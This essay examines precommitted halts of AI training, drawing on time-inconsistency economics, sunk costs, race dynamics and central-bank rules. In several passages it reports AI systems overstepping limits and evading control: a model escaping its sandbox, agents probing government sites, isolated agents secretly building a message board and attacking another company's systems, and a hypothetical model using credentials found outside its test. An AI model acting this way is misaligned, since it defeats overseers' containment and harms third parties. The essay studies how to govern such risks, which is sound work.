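# Time Inconsistency and Sunk Costs as the Case for Precommitted AI Halts

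## The argument for fixing a halt in advance

A precommitted halt is a stop to the training, deployment or use of an AI system under conditions set before any emergency. The alternative is discretion, which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge when the warning comes. Supporters of precommitted halts expect that person to lean towards carrying on, for reasons that economists and psychologists described long before large AI models existed. Critics reply that nobody can describe a new kind of AI failure in advance.

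In a hypothetical case, a developer is eleven weeks into a twelve-week training run that has cost $440 million and needs another $40 million to finish. One evening the testing team reports that in 3 of 200 trials the model used a password it had found outside its test environment. The cause could be a careless test set-up or a model that has learned to get round its limits. Finding out would mean stopping the run for a month, and a rival has announced a release for the following week. The head of training, who proposed the run and defended its budget, has to decide by morning whether to stop it.

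Under a precommitted halt, somebody would have written down before week one that, for example, any use of outside credentials stops the run until reviewers explain it. That observable condition is the trigger, but a complete rule needs more. Hahn, in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, conceded in June 2026 that nobody will believe in a pause without knowing when it would start, when it would end and who would judge disputes, but settled none of these points. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This leaves stopping entirely to discretion, because it names no trigger and no judge except the people who would have to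 change their minds.

Most proposals fall between that remark and a complete rule. An if-then commitment is a pledge to stop work if a model shows a given capability and given safeguards are not in place. Developers usually publish such pledges in a frontier safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Legislators could impose the same structure by law, and Amodei has asked for something close to it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his call to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

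### Three strengths of commitment

The standard image of precommitment comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. People who argue about AI companies' promises frequently use this image, often without saying which part of it they mean.

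The rope corresponds to an automatic mechanism, such as software that freezes the computing cluster when a measured quantity crosses a line. No one has to decide whether to halt, so the halt can't fail because someone loses their nerve. But the trigger has to be something a machine can measure, and the mechanism will act on a faulty reading just as it would on an accurate one. In the invented case, a program could count the 3 trials out of 200 but could not determine whether they mattered.

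The crew corresponds to a rule that a named person must carry out. That person can check whether the trigger has really fired, but can also hesitate. Naming someone matters because otherwise no one in particular has the duty to act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught at the foot of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but none did. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator.

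The weakest precommitment is a published pledge that its author can revise, like Ulysses promising to hold his course without being tied to the mast. Anthropic's new waiting period is a pledge of this kind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The trigger is very clear, but the company calls the practice experimental and can end it. Anthropic could also revise its older and much larger pledge to pause development, which Semafor describes as a "binary trigger", and has since dropped it.

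One participant in the comment thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) argues that a revisable pledge is not a commitment, because what ultimately matters is whether the leadership still wants to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current policy, thinks that is the wrong test. He explains in the piece that he never needed such pledges to be ironclad, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly set for itself. Both can be right, since embarrassment may well be enough to get safeguards built on time but far too little to stop a $480 million run in its last week.

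### The premises

Set out in full, the case for a precommitted halt has four premises.

1. Whoever decides during the emergency will have different leanings from those the same people held beforehand.
2. The shift is predictable, and it favours continuing.
3. A commitment made earlier can hold against the shift.
4. What the commitment saves exceeds what it costs in cases that nobody foresaw.

If all four premises hold, developers should fix at least some conditions for halting while they are still calm. The first premise concerns only changes in leaning, but by week eleven the head of training also knows things that nobody knew in week one, which is a reason to allow discretion. A good rule would screen out the change in leaning and keep the new knowledge, but this is hard when the same person acquires both at the same time.

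### Why the decider leans towards continuing

The second premise has three separate sources, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Time inconsistency means that a plan that is best when made is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose the developer promised before the run to halt at any sign of a model getting round its limits. The promise reassured a regulator, helped to recruit cautious researchers, and made the security team hurry, since a missing safeguard could have stopped the run. By week eleven the developer has all of these benefits. Halting now would earn none of them again and would lose a month, so even a developer with perfect self-control and perfect arithmetic carries on, unless it expects to need its reputation again soon. Outsiders can work this out in advance, in which case the promise reassures nobody to begin with.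 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem for governments in 1977. Clearer thinking doesn't solve it, because the developer has made no error in reasoning. The developer has to give up the power to choose, or arrange beforehand for breaking the promise to hurt it more than losing the month would.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. The $440 million is gone whether the run stops or not, so letting it weigh on the decision is an error. Escalation of commitment is the wider habit of putting more into a failing course of action, often to justify the earlier decision. Barry Staw demonstrated it in experiments in the 1970s. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a study of the same habit in language models, lists causes that researchers have proposed for it in people. Two of them apply to the head of training, who feels that the project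 is nearly complete and is personally accountable for having started it.

Late in a run, some reasons to finish it are sound. Before week one, the developer was weighing the finished model against $480 million, but in week eleven it is weighing the same model against the remaining $40 million plus whatever danger the warning signals. Continuing is now more worthwhile than it was, even to someone who ignores sunk costs. A company's decision to continue near the end therefore does not by itself show that past spending swayed it.

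Escalation is an error of judgment, so the developer can correct it by judging better. It can hand the decision to someone who did not launch the run, or ask whether it would pay $40 million and accept the risk if a stranger offered it the unfinished model today. A binding rule would also work, but it is more restrictive than the problem requires.

Competitive pressure is what a firm stands to lose by halting while its rivals carry on. It depends on what the rivals do, so the firm can't reduce it by thinking more clearly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which this pressure outweighs even the fear of disaster. In simplified form, let F be the payoff from deploying first, S the payoff from coming second, and C the expected loss from a catastrophe that would fall on everyone alike. Deploying yields F − C and waiting yields S − C. The difference is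 F − S, so C doesn't affect the choice, however large it is. This assumes that one firm's waiting leaves the danger unchanged because a rival would deploy something just as risky. If one firm's halt did make catastrophe less likely, C would affect the choice.

A rule that binds only one company does not reduce the pressure from its rivals and may let a less careful company take the lead, so the rule should bind the rivals too. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses the related work. The other developers are told of the failure and pause as well, and work resumes only after precautions are in place. Such a pact needs inspection, because firms may cheat in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to go slowly and finds that cheating becomes more attractive the longer a firm's internal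 progress stays hidden, since the cheat can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

Whether a pact is possible depends on what the rivals want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard comparison, in which every company would prefer that all slow down but none dares to go first. Karnofsky rejected that comparison in February 2026. He wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that an agreement offers little to a company that would rather race. Attitudes have since shifted somewhat. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it in September, though endorsing an essay commits a company to very little.

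A company that commits to a halt alone can protect itself with an escape clause, a stated condition under which the commitment no longer binds. The usual version releases the company when a rival outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model. In the invented case, that clause might well apply in week eleven, with the rival a week from release, which would lift the commitment when the pressure to continue was greatest.

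### Halts that nobody had promised

Companies have halted training without being bound to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, its second pause in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the earlier pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

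These cases disprove the claim that companies with discretion always carry on, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that companies tend to. OpenAI halted in September hours after disclosing incidents from the summer, when lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down, so the warning was public and not especially ambiguous. Anthropic acted before its run began, so it had no unfinished model to abandon. How much it gave up is also unclear. A reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned its computers to other work anyway. The sample is also biased, because companies announce their halts but have little reason to announce the times they saw a warning and carried on.

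### The novelty objection

The main objection to precommitted halts is to premise 4. A rule can only name dangers that its writers thought of, and AI systems keep failing in ways that nobody had thought of. In July 2026, by Perez's account, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and set up a message board, and 700 of them went on to attack another company's systems. A trigger based on one model's knowledge of, say, weapons chemistry would not have fired. This would be a missed emergency, a real danger that sets off no halt. A rule can also cause a false halt, which is set off when there is no real danger. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because a commitment based on a bad forecast makes the right action harder instead of the wrong one. Ulysses had a precise forecast, because Circe had told him about the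 Sirens and what their song would do. If a storm had broken instead, he would have been tied to the mast and unable to command his ship.

A one-way rule addresses part of the objection because it can force a halt but never forbids one, so people may also halt when no trigger has fired. Karnofsky (2023) made this point in *We're Not Ready* when such policies were new, arguing that people can agree that certain conditions justify a pause without agreeing that they are the only ones. If a danger arises that nobody foresaw, the developer has to rely on discretion, roughly as it would with no rule.

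Even with the one-way rule, a head of training under pressure may treat a trigger that has not fired as permission to continue. Staff who spend their time meeting the rule's requirements also have less time for dangers outside it, a problem Karnofsky stresses from experience. And the rule does not prevent false halts, which do more harm the closer the rivals are. The dispute over premise 4 therefore depends on how often triggers fire when there is no real danger, how much false comfort they give, and how many real emergencies resemble something on the list.

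No single kind of evidence bears on all four premises. Economic theory can show that even a rational decision-maker will abandon a sound plan, which supports the first two premises. It can also state the conditions under which a fixed rule beats judgment, as premise 4 requires, but it cannot measure how large either effect is inside an AI company. Experiments on sunk costs and escalation do measure a bias, but they cover only the part of premise 2 that concerns error. For premise 3, the useful evidence comes from fields that already use stopping rules, whose records show how often people obey the rules and how often the rules stop something harmless. The history of Anthropic's pledge also tests premise 3, though only for a promise that the company making it could revise. Company policies and statutes show how strong a commitment anyone has been willing to make. Tests of AI systems and records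 of real incidents are needed to judge whether a trigger written in advance would catch a failure that its writers never imagined.

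## Economic theory: why a sound plan to halt is abandoned

Before 1977, economists who favoured rules had trouble answering a simple defence of discretion. Officials without a rule can do anything that a good rule would make them do, and can also do something else if circumstances change. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a survey of the debate, calls this the "apparent dominance of discretion". Supporters of rules had to reply that officials were incompetent or self-interested, or, as Milton Friedman argued, that they knew too little about when and how strongly their policies would take effect. The head of training in week eleven could likewise argue that an instruction written ten weeks earlier adds nothing, because someone competent and honest will stop the run if stopping is right.

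Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, answered this defence without assuming any of those failings. Their policymakers want what the public wants, know exactly what each policy will do, and take the whole future into account. They still do worse than a rule would, because other people act first, based on what they expect the policymakers to do. By the time the policymakers choose, those actions cannot be changed, so the policymakers ignore how expectations of their choice affected what people did.

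### What the later decision leaves out

A simplified version of the argument needs only two dates. At the first, private people make a decision x. At the second, the government sets a policy p. Society's welfare S depends on both, and because people forecast the policy correctly, x depends on p. A government that fixes p in advance counts two effects of changing it:

dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp)

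A government that waits to choose its policy, p, finds people's early decisions, x, already settled. It therefore considers only the policy's direct effect on welfare, ∂S/∂p, and ignores the effect through x, (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp). Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. Discretion produces the consistent policy, which is usually not the best one. The consistent policy is also the best one only if people's early decisions don't respond to the policy they expect (dx/dp = 0) or don't affect welfare (∂S/∂x = 0). The argument therefore applies to AI only if somebody's early behaviour depends on whether they expect a halt and that behaviour affects safety.

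Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people were sure the government would never provide this protection, they would live elsewhere. They know that it will, so they build houses, and army engineers then build the dams and levees. Each government decision is sensible when it is made, but the government ends up paying to protect houses that should not have been built.

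Patents work the same way in reverse. Once somebody has invented a drug, society gains most by letting everyone copy it. A government that judged each case on its merits would cancel every patent, and inventors who saw this coming would invent less. Hardly anyone proposes such a policy. People argue instead about the terms of the rule, in this case how long a patent should last, so governments can evidently keep some promises they would gain by breaking.

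### The inflation result

Inflation was the example that changed economic policy, and it shows exactly what discretion costs. The derivation here follows Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, but leaves out their random shocks. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, u unemployment, and uₙ the natural rate, meaning the unemployment that remains when inflation surprises nobody. Unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more:

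u = uₙ − a(π − πᵉ), with a > 0

The central bank chooses π to minimise

π² + λ(u − k·uₙ)², with 0 < k < 1

Here λ is the weight on unemployment relative to inflation. Because k is below 1, the bank wants unemployment below the natural rate. Barro and Gordon justify this by arguing that taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its efficient level, so the public wants lower unemployment too.

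When the bank acts, wages are already set, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative to zero gives

π = λa(u − k·uₙ)

The public can do this calculation too, and expects whatever the bank will choose. That means π = πᵉ, so u = uₙ, and

π = λa(1 − k)uₙ

Inflation is above zero, and employment is no higher. A bank forced to deliver zero inflation would have had the same unemployment.

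Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6 per cent, the target is 4 per cent (so k = 2/3), and a = λ = 1. If people expect no inflation, the bank does best to create 1 per cent, which cuts unemployment to 5 per cent and gives a loss of 2. Keeping its promise of zero inflation would have given a loss of 4. But if people expect 1 per cent, the bank's best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. Expectations settle only at 2 per cent, where unemployment is back at 6 per cent and the loss is 8. Although the bank makes its best available choice at every step, its loss ends up twice that of a bank bound to zero inflation.

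Urging a central bank in this position to be more resolute would not help. Barro and Gordon say that advising it to keep prices stable is like advising a firm to get more output from the same inputs.

### The flood plain and the training run

The flood plain example fits AI halts better than the central bank example, because a central bank gains by surprising people, and nothing quite like that happens when somebody decides whether to stop a training run. The government in the flood plain example deceives nobody. Once the houses exist, protecting them is right, so the government protects them, as the builders expected. An AI developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards is in the builders' position. It has to spend the money early, and part of its reason to do so is the fear of a later halt, so a developer that expects no halt will spend too little.

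Suppose safeguards cost the developer 10 and eliminate the danger. Without them, a warning comes with probability 0.5, and some authority must then decide whether to halt. A halt costs society 60, of which 50 falls on the developer. Continuing costs society 40, all of it borne by other people.

| | Authority's response to a warning | Developer's choice | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
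| Discretion | Lets the work continue | No safeguards | 0.5 × 40 = 20 |
| Rule that the developer believes | Would halt | Safeguards | 10 |
| Rule carried out but not believed | Halts | No safeguards | 0.5 × 60 = 30 |

With discretion, the authority continues because 40 is less than 60. The developer can foresee this, so it does not spend 10 on safeguards. If the developer believes the authority will follow a rule, it compares 10 with an expected loss of 0.5 × 50 = 25 and buys the safeguards, so no warning comes and no halt is needed. If the authority follows a rule that the developer did not believe it would follow, society is worse off than with no rule.

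The benefit of the rule therefore comes entirely from what the developer believed before the run. The developer doesn't have to be certain of a halt. If it thinks a halt has probability p, it expects to lose 25p by skipping safeguards, so it adopts them once p is above 0.4. But a rule announced in week eleven, when the safeguards are already missing, can only raise the loss from 20 to 30.

The example also assumes that continuing does less harm than halting once the warning has arrived. If continuing meant a loss to society of 100, the authority would halt without any rule, and the developer, expecting this, would put the safeguards in place. Kydland and Prescott's argument therefore covers warnings that are serious but not serious enough to justify a halt once they have arrived. A clear-headed authority that cares about everyone affected needs no rule to halt for an obvious catastrophe.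 People who want precommitted halts because AI might kill everyone therefore have to rely more on the other reasons an authority might continue, such as misjudgment and rivals. If safeguards are imperfect, so that warnings still come in a share s of protected runs, the expected loss under a rule the developer believes is 10 + 60s, which is lower than under discretion only while s is below one in six.

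Evidence from flood protection partly supports the example of the builders. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimates that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent compared with areas that had none. Nicholas Pinter, a flood researcher interviewed by UC Davis, calls the levee at Natomas, near Sacramento, a "field-of-dreams levee" because it went up around largely empty land and the buildings followed. In both cases people responded to protection that already existed, whereas Kydland and Prescott's argument requires them to respond to protection they expect. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) comes closer to this. It models developers and residents who take flood risk into account when a government proposes a sea wall, and finds that government intervention keeps people on the coast even over the long run.

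A similar lock-in could affect AI systems already in use. Each hospital or bank that comes to depend on a model makes it more expensive to withdraw. A halt then becomes less likely, so depending on the model looks safer. No single house builder can force the government to build a levee, but a large AI developer may be able to make itself too costly to stop, and it knows this. However, an authority can inspect a handful of AI developers much more easily than thousands of builders.

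Inspection matters because the flood-plain problem has solutions other than refusing to build levees. Kydland and Prescott note that the houses go up "in the absence of a law" against building them. American policymakers use a milder version of such a law. Ostriker and Russo describe special flood zones where developers must elevate new homes and homeowners must buy insurance. Prices can help too. Fabian (2024) found that higher premiums reduced new building in Florida and North Carolina after a 2021 reform tied federal flood insurance premiums more closely to actual risk.

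The AI equivalents would be a law that requires safeguards before training begins, or a charge for training without them. In the worked example, either could reduce the loss to 10 without the threat of a halt. A precommitted halt is better only where an authority can recognise a warning more reliably than it can judge safeguards in advance. That may well be true of new kinds of AI system, whose safeguards are hard to assess until someone has seen them fail.

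The developer in the example would oppose the rule, since it pays 10 where it would otherwise have paid nothing, but real developers might not. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer whose technology a second company adapts, with the two sharing the profits. If the legal minimum for the second company is too low, the product can be less safe than it would be without regulation, because the general-purpose developer cuts its own safety spending and leaves the product only just compliant. Minimums slightly above what both companies would have chosen make the product safer and both companies richer, because each would have liked to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law makes that possible.

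### When the planner changes

Strotz (1955) had described another kind of time inconsistency two decades earlier. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* considers one person planning how to spread consumption over time, with no public to form expectations. Strotz assumes that the person gives less weight to consumption that is further away. As a date approaches, its weight rises, and the best plan can change even though the person has learned nothing new.

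Suppose the head of training gives full weight to anything that happens this week and half weight to anything later. A halt in week eleven would cause an immediate loss of 30 and avoid an expected loss of 50 in week fifteen. In week one both losses are in the future, so they count as 15 and 25, and the plan is to halt. In week eleven the immediate loss counts as 30 and the later one still as 25, so the run continues. Strotz proved that the only pattern of discounting that rules out such reversals is one that reduces the weight by the same percentage for each extra week of delay. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn self-control from parents and social pressure.

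Strotz offered two remedies, precommitment and what he called consistent planning. He practised precommitment himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned him interest. Consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. A developer that knows it won't stop in week eleven could refuse to begin without safeguards, or divide the run into stages cheap enough to abandon.

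Strotz also asked why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they give something up to keep their options open. This is close to the novelty objection, and he thought it "of overwhelming importance".

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, attributes the inconsistency in Strotz's theory to preferences that change over time, and the inconsistency in Kydland and Prescott's to the constraints. A secret commitment can solve Strotz's problem, because the only behaviour that has to change is the person's own, but it is useless against Kydland and Prescott's, as the last row of the table shows.

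The theories also give different grounds for preferring the earlier plan. In the worked example, the authority has the same goals before and after the warning, and those goals are better served by a rule that people believe. In Strotz's theory, the plan is disputed between earlier and later selves, whom he compares to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. He found no neutral way to decide which self is right. He suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future unless the dates involved are close, which at least favours writing a halt rule well before the run.

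### Boards, regulators and governments

Strotz's model fits a company's board reasonably well. A board can order its staff to build safeguards, so it doesn't need to frighten them into doing so. The main change between week one and week eleven is that the release gets closer, though sunk costs may add a different kind of error. Kydland and Prescott's problem arises when the board relies on the prospect of a halt to attract recruits or to motivate a security team whose work it cannot check.

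Sometimes a board abandons a halt because of a conflict of interest, which involves neither problem. In the worked example, a board that cared only about the company would weigh a cost of 50 against harm to other people, and would choose to continue in week one as readily as in week eleven. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because it arises even when all households are identical and nobody's interests conflict. A board whose interests conflict with the public's has no sound plan to abandon, so helping it keep to its plans will not protect the public.

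A regulator fits Kydland and Prescott's model almost perfectly, because it needs others to build the safeguards, and their decision depends on what they expect it to do. A binding rule is one solution, but central banks mostly adopted another. The Royal Swedish Academy describes Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to put an independent central bank under someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the AI example, an official who counted the harm from continuing at more than one and a half times its true size would put it above 60 and would halt. Developers who knew this would buy the safeguards.

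From the early 1990s New Zealand, Sweden and Britain, among others, reformed their central banks along these lines, giving them more independence and clearer goals. The Academy reports that empirical research supports the idea that such reforms lower inflation without raising average unemployment. These reforms are the best-known practical success of the case against discretion, and they worked largely by changing who exercises that discretion.

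Governments have both problems, and elections make the second one worse. Developers base their spending on what they expect a government to do, as they do with a regulator. But a government's preferences can change overnight when another party takes office, and it can repeal its own laws. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might pass economic rules that take effect only after two years, and that changing rules should be slow "in all but emergency situations". That exception is sensible for tax rates, but a rule for halting AI is meant for emergencies, so the exception would let a government suspend the rule whenever it was needed.

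### Reputation instead of a rule

A decision-maker who will face the same situation again may keep a promise without being bound to, so that others will believe the next one. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) examines how much this can achieve for a central bank. In the model, people trust the bank as long as it did what they expected in the previous period. If it creates surprise inflation, they expect the discretionary inflation rate in the next period, after which trust returns. The bank weighs what it gains now from surprise inflation against what it loses next period.

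Reputation can lower inflation here, but not as far as a binding rule can. If the bank breaks a promise of zero inflation, it gains exactly as much as it loses one period later. Because it discounts the later loss, it would break the promise, and people know this, so they don't believe it. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the discretionary rate, where q is the weight it gives next period relative to this one. If q is 0.9, inflation is about 5 per cent of the discretionary rate, which is nearly as good as a rule. If q is 0.5, it is a third of that rate.

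The same reasoning applies to the authority in the AI example. Suppose a developer has skipped safeguards and a warning has appeared. Letting the run continue saves society 20. But developers will then stop believing in halts, and each later run will have an expected loss of 20 instead of 10. Even if the authority doesn't discount the future, it has reason to halt only if the lost trust would affect more than two later runs. In a one-off emergency there are no later runs, so the authority lets the run continue. The developer expects this, so the outcome is the same as under discretion.

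Barro and Gordon had already called reputation a "fragile" substitute for a rule in their earlier paper, and gave three reasons that carry over to AI:

- A known final round destroys it. Nobody protects a reputation in the last round, so it is worth nothing in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the end is only probable, reputation may survive, but it weakens as the end becomes more likely. A developer that thinks the first company to reach some decisive capability will win for good may treat its current run as the last round.
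- A single large temptation can outweigh all the future benefits of being trusted. In the worked example, if a halt cost 140 instead of 60, lost trust would have to affect more than ten later runs.
- Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the promise was broken. Policymakers can blame inflation on events, or announce that a bad old regime has ended and ask for trust again. An AI developer can similarly say that a warning was a testing error, or publish a new safety policy.

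They also observed that reputation seems to work well enough in some areas without formal rules, and that nobody understood very well why. Karnofsky's point about embarrassment is also an argument about reputation, and it is most convincing for duties that recur often, such as publishing test results on time.

Emergencies cause a further difficulty. Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper also considers a central bank that knows, when it acts, how valuable surprise inflation would be. Under the best policy that reputation can support, the bank builds trust by keeping inflation painfully low in ordinary times, so that it can inflate in a war or a similar crisis, when the gains are largest. An AI developer that followed this pattern would stop promptly for small warnings in quiet months, then rely on the trust it had built to carry on when stopping would be most expensive.

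Penalties can partly make up for the limits of reputation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and peers or an institution punish those who sign and then break it. In the short races it considers, this always produces good outcomes for society, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes does harm. A large enough penalty could hold even in a one-off emergency. But somebody has to impose it after the violation, when punishing a leading developer may have downsides and forgiving it may look sensible, so the punisher also needs a reason to follow through.

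## Economic theory: when a fixed rule beats judgment

The central bank in the inflation example did twice as badly with discretion as it would have done if bound to zero inflation. But nothing unexpected ever happened to that bank. Once the economy suffers shocks, an unbending promise has a cost of its own, because the bank can no longer soften a recession that nobody predicted. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, compare the two costs. Let k be the gap between the output society wants and the output that wage-setters aim for, which is what tempts the bank to create inflation. Let V be the variance of the shocks to productivity, a measure of how large they tend to be. If society dislikes inflation and lost output equally, and the bank controls inflation exactly, the expected losses are

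discretion: 2k² + V/2

zero inflation whatever happens: k² + V

With k = 2 and no shocks, these are the losses of 8 and 4 from the earlier example. The fixed rule is better when V is less than 2k², so the choice depends on how strong the temptation is compared with the surprises.

A rule that specified the bank's response to every shock would produce a loss of only k² + V/2, which is less than either. But nobody can write such a rule for unprecedented shocks. Flood and Isard give the example of the 1970s oil price rises, which policymakers did not fully understand at the time. They think a central bank can write rules for recurring events, but that waiting to learn the right response to a rare event may be very harmful. They recommend combining a simple rule, which outsiders can check, with some discretion. The difficulty is allowing that discretion without bringing back the temptation the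 rule is meant to remove.

### A break-even calculation for halts

The same comparison works for AI halts. Suppose a trigger fires 100 times over many training runs, and 20 of these warnings are real. A missed emergency causes a loss of 100, a halt causes a loss of 5, and a halt always averts the harm. A rule that halts every time the trigger fires causes a total loss of 100 × 5 = 500.

A judge with discretion is more selective, and wrongly halts on only 8 of the 80 false warnings. If the judge halts on a share h of the real ones, the total cost is

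2000(1 − h) + 100h + 40 = 2040 − 1900h

The terms on the left are the losses from missed emergencies, halts on real warnings and false halts. A judge who catches every real warning has a total loss of only 140, far less than the rule's. But the rule does better if h is below about 0.81, so a judge who misses four or more of the 20 emergencies does worse than the rule.

The developer will rarely know h in advance, but only its average matters, because the loss falls in a straight line as h rises. A judge who is equally likely to catch 95 per cent or 50 per cent of emergencies catches 72.5 per cent on average, and does worse than the rule.

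If a halt costs 20 instead of 5, always halting costs 2000 and the judge costs 2160 − 1600h, so the rule now beats the judge only if h is below 0.10. The change is so large because one warning in five is real, so ignoring a warning costs 20 on average, the same as a halt. Always halting is therefore no better than never halting. A judge with h = 0.10 stops a tenth of the real warnings and a tenth of the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. Any judge who can tell real warnings from false ones even slightly will beat the rule.

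Halting at every warning from a trigger is therefore worthwhile only if the share of its warnings that are real exceeds the cost of a halt divided by the cost of an emergency. People who expect an AI emergency to be catastrophic can accept a very unreliable trigger. If a missed emergency cost 10,000 and a halt cost 20, one real warning in 500 would be enough, and the judge would have to catch more than 99 per cent of emergencies to do better than the rule. At those stakes, the rule matters only if the judge misreads the danger or does not bear its full cost.

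### Appointing someone stricter

One way to keep some judgment is to appoint a stricter decision-maker, as some governments did at their central banks. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that under a stricter central banker, employment varies more than it should when supply shocks are large. He proves that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who put infinite weight on it would ignore even a severe recession.

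In the halt example, suppose a cautious safety officer catches 19 of the 20 real warnings but also halts on 30 false ones. The missed emergency causes a loss of 100 and the 49 halts a loss of 245, for a total of 345. The total is 500 under the rule and 710 under an ordinary judge who catches 70 per cent of emergencies. If each halt causes a loss of 20 instead of 5, the cautious officer's total rises to 1080 and the ordinary judge's to 1040, so the extra caution reduces losses only while false halts do fairly little harm.

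Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, find that appointing a strict central banker can be worthwhile even when the government also controls the banker with written targets or contracts. In their model, wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they sign wage contracts, so the pressure towards inflation varies and the government may be unable to remove all of it with targets. The pressure to continue a training run also varies, depending on the money already spent and how close rivals are. A developer with good halt triggers may therefore still gain from appointing a cautious safety officer.

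A strict official may be too strict in a disaster. The government can guard against this by keeping the power to dismiss the official, with some harm to itself if it does so. An ordinary shock does not justify that harm, so the official can safely stay strict. The government would accept the harm in an extreme shock, and an official who knows this will relax the policy before being dismissed. The government therefore gets flexibility when it needs it, perhaps without ever dismissing anybody.

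### Escape clauses that cost something to use

A developer's board could have a similar power to override a halt at a price. Suppose a warning is real one time in five, as before, so that continuing costs society 20 on average. Only the board knows what this halt would cost the company. The cost is usually 5, but might be 50 if the run could not be restarted. The board should override the halt only if halting would cost the company more than 20.

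If a board expects to bear only a quarter of an emergency's total harm of 20, it will override any halt that costs more than 5. Charging the board 15 to use the escape clause, which equals the harm it would otherwise ignore, raises its cost of continuing to 20. It then overrides a halt only when halting would cost more than the total harm. A smaller charge would let the board override too often, and a very large one would turn the clause into a rigid rule.

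Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, examines this kind of arrangement in the European Monetary System, whose members fixed their exchange rates but could change them under stress if they accepted some political damage. He finds that a well-designed escape clause can do better than both a permanently fixed rate and full discretion. The penalty has to fall on the policymaker without costing society anything, like a salary cut whose savings go into the government's budget.

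Even the correct penalty may fail, however, because people adjust to the possibility that the government will use the clause. In simplified form, the government devalues its currency if

(φ + k + u)² > C

Here φ is the devaluation that workers expected when they agreed their wages, k is the government's standing temptation to devalue, u is the shock and C is the political penalty for devaluing. Suppose k = 1 and C = 9. If workers expect no devaluation, the government devalues only when the shock exceeds 2. If they expect a devaluation of 1 and demand higher wages to compensate, a shock of just over 1 is enough. Expecting a devaluation therefore makes one more likely, which can justify the expectation. Even if the government doesn't devalue, the higher wages keep people out of work. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy at the time, and showed that the result can be far worse than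 a permanently fixed rate.

A developer could get into the same position. If staff expect the board to override any halt, they won't prepare for one, so they will promise customers a release date and make no other plans for the computing cluster. A halt then costs more, so the board overrides it, as everyone expected. *Coordinated Pausing* relays the sensible advice that developers should plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising particular release dates.

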